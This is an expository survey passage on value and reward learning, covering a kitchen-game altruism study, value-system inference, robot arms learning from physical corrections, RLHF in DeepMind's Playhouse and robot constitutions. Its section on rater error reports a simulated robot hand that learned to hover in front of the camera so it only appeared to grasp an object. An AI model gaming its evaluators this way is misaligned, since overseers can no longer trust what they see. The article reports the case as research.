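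The experiment supports the published abstract better than it supports Rao's suggestion, mainly because the researchers measured behaviour and did not ask what players believed or intended. The paper lists this as its first limitation. One player may have shared out of sympathy, another because the exclamation mark looked like an instruction, and a third in the hope of getting an onion back. All three would leave an onion on the bridge, but only the sympathetic player would be likely to give money to a stranger who can't repay it. Players who kept their onions are just as hard to interpret. The tutorials required them to show that they could move around, carry ingredients and deliver soup, so some may not have thought of using the bridge.

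The word "cultural" also depends on the researchers' choice to sort the recordings by ethnicity before training. An appendix reports that men shared more than women in round 1, and that this effect was twice as large as the difference between the ethnic groups. Women made up 78% of the White sample and 52% of the Latino sample. The ethnic difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but they report no such adjustment to the recordings that trained the agents. Part of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may therefore reflect gender. If they had sorted by gender instead, the same method might well have produced a "male" agent and a "female" agent that differed even more.

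Each agent also reflects the average behavior of its group. Because the groups overlap so much, the Latino-trained agent would predict many individual Latino players poorly, and an assistant that inferred someone's generosity from their ethnicity would often be wrong.

The paper's other limitations mostly concern how little the game covers, since it involves two groups, one kind of helping and one obvious way to help. Participants received the same $2 however many soups they made, so being generous lost them points but no money, and the researchers think this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups. They also note that nobody has yet had Latino and White people play the donation game, and write that the AI would be "culturally misaligned" if people's choices there did not match the agents'. They cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently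 when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a new description can change how people play the same game, a reward learned from the kitchen game may not be a good guide to how people give money.

### Separating what a value means from how much it matters

The reward functions from the kitchen game combine what counts as altruism in that setting with how much a player cares about it. A method by Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and several co-authors separates the two. Their "grounding" gives every option a score for each value, such as how comfortable a route is, and a person's "value system" is the set of weights that person gives those scores.

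*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a driver choosing between two routes who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver values efficiency more than sustainability but still takes the motorway, which is the less efficient route, because its advantage on sustainability is large enough to compensate. The driver would go through the city only if efficiency counted more than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. Somebody who saw only the choice might easily conclude that the driver cared more about sustainability.

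The method learns the grounding from comparisons on one value at a time, such as which of two routes is more comfortable. It then applies IRL to a person's behaviour to find the weights. The researchers first tried this on simulated agents whose true weights they knew, and gave the learner each agent's complete policy. In a burning building, simulated firefighters balanced "professionalism" (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving lives at all costs). The method recovered their weights almost exactly.

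On a map of part of Shanghai's road network, the method reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but got some of the weights wrong. One simulated driver gave a weight of 0 to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, which the method estimated as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Driving on fast roads in the simulation also used less fuel, so several sets of weights led to the same routes, even though the method was given the meaning of each value in advance.

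### Finding groups from choices

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used data from real people and inferred the groups from their choices. The data came from a survey of 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller chose nine times between two connections that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

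The researchers assumed that three values mattered: saving time, saving money and comfort. They defined comfort themselves, without asking the travellers, and counted a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. If it was better on only one of these, which happened in 28% of cases, they left the comparison to the algorithm.

The algorithm sorts the travellers as follows:

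1. Start with some assignment of travellers to groups.
2. Adjust each group's weights to fit its members' choices, while keeping the groups' preferences distinct.
3. Move each traveller to the group whose weights best match that traveller's choices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, occasionally making random changes so that the search does not get stuck.

With everyone in one group, the learned weights matched 81% of choices on average. Three groups raised this to 84.5%.

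| Main value | Travellers | Choices matched | On business | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | about 262 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | about 88 | 80% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | about 38 | 82% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

The algorithm had no information about why people were travelling, so the pattern in the last two columns suggests that the groups reflect a real difference, though it may not be one of values. The survey recorded one purpose for each traveller, and the same person might pay for a fast train to a meeting but take a cheap one to go shopping. The time group could contain people who were in a hurry that day. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to observe the same people on different kinds of trip.

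Grouping people by their choices at least avoids assuming that ethnicity is what matters. The same algorithm could group the kitchen players by how readily they shared. Because the ethnic groups overlap so much in this respect, each cluster would probably contain many people from both.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of actions, again with simulated agents. As the method learns, the agents repeatedly compare pairs of behaviours, indicating which one they prefer overall and which one better serves each value. In a version of the firefighter problem, 15 agents had five different sets of weights between them. The method found four groups in eight runs out of ten and five in the other two, and it predicted 97% of the agents' overall preferences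 in comparisons held back for testing. An earlier method that does not look for groups predicted 92%.

The other, harder setting had 28 simulated drivers with 14 different sets of weights on reaching the destination, pedestrians' safety and comfort. The method merged the drivers into four to six groups and predicted 91% of their preferences, compared with 89% for the earlier method. Some merging is deliberate, because the method favours a short list of distinct groups. In some runs, two groups had different preferences but the same best policy, so nobody could have told them apart by watching them act.

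### Who chooses the values

People supply the list of values in advance, so if a value that influences behaviour is missing, the method has to explain that behaviour using the values on the list. Something similar may have happened in the train example. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues put all the travellers in one group, the algorithm gave nearly all the weight to comfort. They suspect that it exploited the 28% of cases in which they had left comfort undefined. The algorithm may therefore have learned to define "comfort" as whatever best predicted the travellers' choices.

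They also trained an ordinary reward model on the same choices, with no named values. It matched 96% of the choices, compared with 81% for a single set of weights on the three values, but its scores agreed with the definitions of time, cost and comfort about half the time or less. The researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences are more complicated than a weighted sum of a few simple values. They accept the lower accuracy of the weighted sum because people can read and check the weights. Later work may replace it with something more flexible. Whether values can be weighed on one scale at all is a separate dispute.

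The method also assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means, which the researchers admit may not hold in a multicultural society. They give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. In the kitchen game, a player with the first view has no obligation to help a stranger who hasn't helped them, while a player with the second should start passing onions right away. If a learner assumed that both players meant an equal division of work, it would conclude that the first player cared less about fairness, when the two actually disagreed about what fairness requires.

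## A robot arm corrected by hand

Unlike the players in the kitchen game, a person standing next to a robot arm can step in when it learns the wrong thing from them. Suppose the arm is carrying a coffee mug from a cupboard to a table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The person reaches out and pushes the arm down.

Robots that work near people have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, a common method, the arm moves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It gives way under the hand and returns when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treated the push as evidence that the robot's reward function was wrong, since otherwise the person would have had no reason to intervene.

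### From a push to a new weight

As in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or height above the table. The robot plans the path with the highest total reward under its current weights. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the person knows the right weights, dislikes effort, and follows noisy rationality when deciding how to push. When the robot senses a push, it takes four steps:

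1. Bend the planned path in the direction of the push. The push lasts only a moment, so the robot spreads the change smoothly along the path and treats the result as the path the person wants.
2. Add up each feature along the planned path and along the bent one.
3. Update the weights with the rule below.
4. Plan a new path for the rest of the task.

new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals on bent path − feature totals on planned path)

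The number α sets the size of the step. The rule follows from noisy rationality and the assumption that the right weights are probably close to the robot's starting weights. To keep up with the person, the robot stores only its best guess of the weights, so it has no record of how uncertain that guess is.

Suppose the planned path has five points, at heights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 metres above the table. The person pushes the middle point down by 0.2 metres. The robot lowers the points on either side by 0.1 metres each and leaves the ends where they are, so the sum of the heights falls from 2.0 to 1.6. If the weight on height was 0 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 0.5 × (1.6 − 2.0) = −0.2. The negative weight penalises height, so the robot plans a lower path. If the mug is still too high, the person pushes again and the weight falls further.

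Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup and made one of three mistakes: tilting it, lifting it too high or moving it over a laptop. Participants corrected each mistake twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. Because people's preferences might have differed, the researchers chose the right path and showed it to participants beforehand.

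With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm came closer to the right path (p < 0.0001 for each). They rated how well each robot understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, giving the learning robot an average of 5.1 and the other robot 1.7. But they did not find the learning robot easier to predict. One participant said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

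The baseline robot learned nothing, so it was easy to outperform. The researchers also simplified the problem by including only two features in the reward function, speed and whichever feature the participant was correcting, so the robot never had to work out which feature a push was meant to change.

With more features, a small slip of the hand can change weights that the person didn't mean to change. Suppose the downward push in the example also moves the arm slightly towards a laptop, and a feature for closeness to the laptop rises by 0.1. If its weight was −0.3, the rule changes it to −0.25, and the robot becomes a little less careful about the laptop. One remedy is to update only the feature that the push changed most, which here is height. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a longer journal version of the work, reports that when only one feature needed correcting, this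 restriction protected the weights that were already right but made the wrong one harder to correct. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), the robot instead infers the weights from a whole series of pushes.

### When the robot lacks the right feature

A more serious failure happens when the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. Suppose the person twists the arm to keep the cup upright, but the only feature the robot can adjust is distance from the table. The twist also moves the arm up or down a little, so the robot changes the weight it gives to that distance. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, show an example in which the arm began to swing up and down as a result. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because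 the robot only compares the reward functions it can represent, and all of them are wrong.

Their solution gives β, the reliability number in noisy rationality, a second use. If a push looks like a poor choice under every available reward function, the value of β that fits it best is low. The person may be careless, but it is also possible that the robot is missing a feature. To estimate β quickly, the robot compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed its features by the same amount:

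β = k / (2λ × (effort of actual push − effort of gentlest push))

Effort is the square of the push's strength, λ is the penalty per unit of effort, and *k* is the number of independent directions a push can act in, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose λ is 1 and a push has an effort of 10. If the person pushed almost straight down, the gentlest push that lowers the arm as much might have an effort of 9, which makes β 3.5. If the person was mostly twisting the cup, a push with an effort of 3 might have lowered the arm as much, which makes β 0.5.

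To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people after telling them what to correct. The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability that its features can explain a new push. The lower the probability, the less it updates its weights, and if the probability is close to zero, it leaves them unchanged.

Another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot had the relevant feature, the new method did as well as the old one. When it lacked the feature, the new method kept the arm significantly closer to the right path (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unwanted learning. They did not rate the robot as better at understanding what they wanted, which is unsurprising because the method can only stop the robot from learning the wrong thing.

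The method can also fail to detect that the robot lacks a feature for what people care about. The researchers asked people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for that distance. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some people's paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were trying to keep the cup away from the laptop. Starting with more features would not necessarily help, because a robot that can represent more reward functions is more likely to find a wrong one that fits.

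### Teaching a new feature

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask the person to teach it that feature. In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the person does this with "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, the person holds the arm directly over the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should decrease along the trace, so every pair of points provides a comparison, and a trace of 10 points provides 45. Ten such traces provide 540, including comparisons that treat all the starting points as equal in value and all the end points as equal in value.

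A small neural network learns from these comparisons to give each situation a value between 0 and 1. The robot adds this new feature to its list with a weight of zero, goes back to the push it could not explain, and updates the weight. In tests on a real arm and with users in a simulation, this took less human input than learning from demonstrations of the whole task, and the learned reward worked better in new situations. But the network had trouble when Bobu and colleagues gave it both positions and angles, so they gave it only one or the other, which meant somebody still had to know which kind of information mattered. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can teach all the features first, one by one, and then demonstrate how to combine them.

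A trace can be as ambiguous as a push, because if a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested four models in this situation, and none learned from the arm's movements that only the laptop mattered. They then kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop. One model learned roughly the right feature. Two others marked too wide an area as off limits, and the 2020 method failed because its input included too little about the scene. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would find it natural to correct a robot by moving objects.

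### A robot that asks what it has missed

Even when the robot has the right feature, the demonstrations may contain little information about it. Suppose someone guides the arm across a cluttered table several times, always keeping the cup upright but passing the laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) represents this by giving each feature its own β for how much attention the person paid to it. The demonstrations look the same whether the feature has zero weight or received zero attention.

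Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, goes through a list of features and removes those that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varies from one demonstration to the next.
3. It compares this with simulated demonstrators who attended to some features and ignored others, because a normal amount of variation for one feature may be large for another.
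4. It picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variation.

The robot then names the feature, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It learns from the combined data, using the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and the original ones for everything else.

Merker and colleagues first tried this on a simulated arm with four relevant features: the cup's tilt, its height above the table, and its distance from a laptop and from a person. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these, then up to five more on request. When the robot asked about the features it had detected as neglected, its reward function generally improved faster than when it asked about random ones, and it did nearly as well as when the researchers told it which features were missing.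 There was less room for improvement when the demonstrations neglected height, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to stay low anyway.

In the user study, 12 people taught a real arm under three conditions. The robot either only asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person demonstrated each of two tasks three times per condition, for 216 demonstrations in all. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward function improved. A change of 1 would equal the difference between the worst and best paths in the test set.

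| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Asked without explanation | −0.018 |
| Showed its own attempt | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the range. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the robot perform slightly worse.

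Most of the benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers gave no special weighting to demonstrations that followed an explanation, the average change was −0.017, about the same as without an explanation. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. However, only the explanation justifies the weighting, because without it the robot can't determine which feature the person had in mind. After watching the robot's attempt, participants often misidentified the problem.

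People also interpreted the request in two ways. Some took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far from the laptop as they could. Compared with when the robot gave no explanation, the average distance barely changed, but the spread between participants more than doubled. Participants did not find the task less tiring when the robot named the feature, and only five of the 12 preferred this condition. Another five preferred to see the robot's attempt, often because it gave them something concrete to fix.

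The study did not test the hardest parts of the problem, which are detecting what real people have neglected and distinguishing neglect from indifference. The researchers told participants to care about all four features, and the robot always named the right one. The robot also can't ask about a feature that is not on its list. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could ask whether an uncertain feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

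### What else the person could have done

All these methods depend on an assumption about what else the person could have done. A push downwards is evidence about height because the person could have pushed in another direction or not at all. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other kinds of evidence, including the untrodden carpet, and call it reward-rational choice. The table lists the person's assumed options in four cases.

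| Evidence | Implied options | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The paths themselves |
| Correction | Every push the person could have made | The bent paths that result |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping here, or finishing the planned path |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that could have led to each state |

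The options available to a person determine what the robot can learn from their choice. A demonstration that ends at the goal is evidence that the person wants to reach it, because many other paths would have ended elsewhere. A correction by hand doesn't provide this evidence, because the path's start and end stay fixed whichever way the person pushes. The robot can also learn from the kind of feedback the person chooses. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it by hand, perhaps because a push would not have been enough.

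*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for the last row of the table. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room. The robot considers different reward functions Alice might have, simulates what she would have done under each, and checks how often the room would have ended up as it is now.

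Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would break it on half of all trips across the room, while someone who cared never would. After one trip, an intact vase is twice as likely if Alice cares about it. After five trips, it is 32 times as likely. The robot adds this inference about Alice's preferences to her instruction and walks around the vase.

The method worked in four of five small simulated worlds. In one of the four, Alice had used a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot inferred that it should replace the battery when the train ran low. Two methods that penalise side effects in general did this only if the instruction mentioned the train. In the fifth world, the vase was far from Alice's route and would have survived whatever she wanted, so the robot learned nothing about it and broke it on the way to the door. The robot avoided the vase when the researchers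 did not tell it where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she might have broken it.

The conclusions also depend on how long Alice has been there. Two apples in a basket suggest that she wants apples if she has just arrived, but not if she has had time to pick many more. Shah and colleagues gave the robot the relevant features and a complete model of how the world works, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also point out that people's actions leave no evidence of some preferences. For example, people want oxygen in the air, but they did not put it there.

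*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

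Such mistakes are often harmless. In simulations with randomly chosen sets of options, the median loss was zero for every type of error. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the losses cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one. But a small, plausible error can still cause a substantial loss. In one simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed some lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The resulting mistake lost 0.67 points of reward in a world where reaching the goal was worth 2.

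The worst results came when the person's options only partly overlapped with those the robot assumed, and the best option was one the person didn't have. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst of the robot's assumed options under the true reward function, and the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. Something similar could happen with the arm and the mug if a wall prevented the person from pushing the arm sideways around a laptop, and the person lifted it over the laptop instead. A robot that didn't account for the wall would infer that the person likes the mug to be high up. If the person did something the robot had thought impossible, the robot could detect its mistake and fall back on a safe default, but nothing reveals the mistake when the robot assumes an option the person never had.

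## Human feedback for agents in a simulated house, and for robots since

A person correcting a robot arm by hand has to stand within reach and know which way to push. Judging an attempt is often easier. Someone who can't do or explain a backflip can still tell which of two attempts looks more like one. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used such judgements to train simulated robots. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices and used its output as the robot's reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The network is called a reward model, and the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers later used to train chatbots.

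### From comparisons to scores

A reward model gives every recorded attempt a score. To connect scores with choices, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the rule predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

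The rule also converts preferences into score differences. If raters prefer clip A to clip B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1, so A must score ln 3, or about 1.1, more than B. If they also prefer clip B to clip C three times in four, A must score about 2.2 more than C, and the rule predicts that raters will prefer A to C nine times in ten. If they do so only six times in ten, no set of scores fits all three results exactly, and the reward model can only approximate them.

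Training adjusts the network after each comparison or batch of comparisons. If the network gave A a 73% chance of being picked and the rater picks A, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the rater picks B, training narrows the gap with an adjustment almost three times as strong, because the prediction was further off. After enough comparisons, the network can score attempts that nobody has judged.

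### The Playhouse

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind applied this idea to the Playhouse, a simulated house for two players. The "setter" gives instructions or asks questions, and the "solver" responds by moving around, handling objects and talking. A programmer would struggle to write a reward function for this, because even a request to set a cup down nearby can be worded and carried out in many ways, depending on what people mean by "near".

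The researchers built their agent in five stages:

1. Pairs of people played the two roles in five-minute episodes, and an agent learned to imitate the solvers.
2. People gave instructions to this agent. In some episodes, a second person watched, took control of the agent's body when it was failing, and then handed control back.
3. Raters watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and clicked on moments when it had made progress towards the instructed goal or moved away from it.
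4. A reward model learned to predict these marks.
5. The agent practised by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward, while continuing to imitate people.

The raters made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. In one episode, the setter asked the agent to put a tissue roll on the bathtub. Raters gave positive marks when the agent picked up the roll and when it put the roll in the right place. They gave negative marks for errors such as dropping an object on the floor.

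The 2017 raters compared short clips of the same task, but comparing one Playhouse episode with another would have been difficult. Episodes could differ in their rooms, tasks and conversations, and even two that started identically would soon diverge. Abramson and colleagues therefore compared moments within a single episode. They took a positive mark between two moments to mean that the rater preferred the later one, and a negative mark to mean that the rater preferred the earlier one. They left out pairs with both kinds of mark in between and applied the Bradley-Terry rule to the rest. They call the result an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model.

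They also created artificial mistakes by swapping the instruction or the solver's words with those from another episode in about a third of the episodes. The reward model then had to learn whether the behaviour fitted the request, and could not just reward movement that looked competent.

The model's score for an episode so far is its "utility". The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

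reward = utility after the step − utility before the step

The table shows how this might work for the tissue roll, with invented numbers.

| Event | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Episode starts | 0 | – |
| Agent picks up the roll | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Agent drops it | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Agent retrieves it and puts it on the bathtub | 2.5 | +2.2 |

The rewards add up to 2.5, the difference between the final and initial utilities. An agent that kept picking up the roll and dropping it would gain nothing if the utility fell back each time. The textbook vacuum robot could gain by repeatedly dumping dirt and cleaning it up, because its reward counts each cleaning and ignores the dumping.

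For the practice stage, the researchers recreated the start of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. This was much cheaper than using live people, but a replayed setter can't respond to the agent, even if it asks which of two cups the setter meant.

### How well it worked

In live tests, people gave the new agent instructions for five minutes and judged whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone, and finished faster. The paper gives that success rate as both 92% and 93% of the rate for human solvers, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. The improvement was larger for movement than for answering questions.

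The strongest argument for learning the reward comes from a comparison with scripted rewards. The team had six simple tests that a program could score, such as putting one named object next to another. Agents trained on these scores did well on the tests, but human raters judged that they did poorly on 162 scenarios from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. Abramson and colleagues presume that these agents could not cope with the variety of human requests. The agent trained on human marks had never received the scripted rewards, yet it succeeded about twice as often as the imitating agent on the "next to" test.

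The process can also be repeated. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes in which setters asked the imitating agent to build a tower, then trained a new agent on raters' marks. They collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent, updated the reward model and trained a second agent, which scored better than people at building towers. Repetition matters because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, and an improving agent starts to behave in new ways.

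### Carrying out an instruction and judging it

The reward model learned what counts as doing what someone asked, including many details that people rarely spell out, such as how close "near" is. This is useful information about what people want, and it fits narrow value learning, which aims at good behaviour within one domain.

The raters marked progress towards the instructed goal, whatever it was, and nobody asked them whether the instruction was sensible. The tests likewise measured success at carrying out instructions. If a setter had asked for the tissue roll to go on a lit stove, a rater following these guidelines would probably have marked each step towards the stove as progress. The raters could also mark conspicuous mistakes, so the reward model may have learned some general care with objects.

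To fill this gap, researchers would need to include harmful or foolish instructions and ask raters when refusing was the better response, rather than just collect more marks of the same kind. They would also need a setter who could answer when the agent asks "Are you sure?" In an assistance game, the agent treats an instruction as evidence about a goal it doesn't yet know, so asking can be part of the task.

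### When raters are wrong or disagree

Raters can judge only what they see. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers added lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. Collecting more comparisons tends to cancel out random mistakes, but it would not have solved this problem because every rater saw the same misleading picture. An agent trained on approval can learn to exploit mistakes that raters share.

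Playhouse raters watched through the agent's own camera, so they could easily have missed something it knocked over behind it. The final tests partly checked for this, because the setters who judged success were in the house with the agent.

Raters may also be short-sighted. Abramson and colleagues point out that it is easier to judge what has just happened than its long-term effect, and that their method weights every mark equally. Suppose a setter wants a box from the back of a shelf, and the agent has to take everything else off to reach it. If raters usually mark dropping things on the floor as a step backwards, the agent may avoid clearing the shelf. The researchers suggest collecting judgements over longer stretches, but then there would be fewer of them to learn from.

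Even a reward model that predicts raters' choices well can produce a bad policy. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, note that earlier research has documented this repeatedly. One reason is that reinforcement learning searches for behaviour with a high score, and may find it where the model has little data and overestimates the reward.

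Disagreement between raters is a separate problem from rater error. Suppose 60% of raters want a household robot to work fast and 40% want it to work quietly. The Bradley-Terry rule scores a clip of fast work about 0.4 higher than a clip of quiet work, just as it would if everyone slightly preferred speed and often answered carelessly. A robot that maximises this score will always work fast, even for the people who wanted quiet. The Playhouse data contain little information about such differences because each episode had only 1.2 raters on average.

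Kalra and colleagues treat conflicting answers as a sign that people may want different things. Their method turns each recorded attempt into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected attempt's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the main directions in which these differences vary across the crowd. In a driving simulation, for example, people might differ in how they weigh speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. After a new user answers a few comparisons, the method estimates how much weight that user gives each direction, and the agent learns a policy for them.

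The method does not need a record of who gave which answer. In simulated tasks, it predicted new users' preferences more accurately than an earlier method that needs this record, and it took less computation to train. But when answers are anonymous, two people who disagree look the same as one person who can't decide, so only the new user's own answers can show which preferences belong together.

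Brain signals might let people give feedback without pressing a button. Electrodes on the scalp can detect a characteristic response a fraction of a second after a person notices an error. In 2017, researchers at MIT and Boston University used this response to make a robot change course when it started to sort an object into the wrong bin. The signal is noisy. It also shows only that something looked wrong, so a person fooled by the camera angle would still give the wrong feedback.

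### Robots since 2025

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it on demonstrations by people operating robots.

In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, corrections and judgements. After learning from demonstrations, the robot practises while a person stands ready to take over by remote control. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. These labels, like those in the Playhouse, record whether the task was done, and a second network learns from them to predict how close the robot is to finishing. The robot then learns to favour actions that improve the prediction, and the method automatically counts the person's corrections as improvements.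 Robots trained this way made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry in real homes. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model observes the room, plans the steps and talks to people, while another controls the body. A smaller version can adapt to a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that, by the company's own figures, the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

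The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026) introduces it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them into the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. The company also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task.

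The company did not disclose how many attempts the factory trial involved, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). If there were 25 attempts and one failure, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. With 1,000 attempts, the reported success rate would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. The gains on the other tasks are also hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 100% improvement could mean a rise from 45% to 90% or from 5% to 10%.

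### Rules that come from text

Success rates like these don't show whether a robot knows which tasks it should refuse. In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Current models can process English, so developers can put rules directly into the instructions the model receives. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list of rules a robot constitution. Their team at Google DeepMind generated the rules automatically:

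1. Take an image from a video of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks in a home or office.
2. Ask a vision-language model for a change that would make the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and have an image generator make the change.
3. Ask the vision-language model to describe possible situations for the new image, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each, and to write rules against the undesirable ones.
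4. Combine the rules into a constitution, and amend them automatically with the help of difficult cases.

Whether an action is right depends on the situation as much as on the image. Picking up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table may be right for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner dishes.

The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise undesirable instructions. Some of its questions come from hospital injury reports. In one, a man slices carrots with a mandoline, a kitchen tool with a fixed blade, and the instruction is to forget the guard. Injury reports contain the rare cases in which leaving the guard off hurt someone. A robot that learned by watching cooks might see many leave it off without getting hurt, and conclude that the guard doesn't matter.

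With the best generated constitution, the model's answers matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatically amending one constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect differences between people, since Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability is subjective.

Very little of this knowledge comes from watching people act. A model wrote the situations, instructions and rules, drawing on its training data. The benchmark contains about 2.9 million instructions, of which 1,140 have human labels, all in the test set. The videos show people at work, but the method uses them only as background and infers nothing from what those people chose to do.

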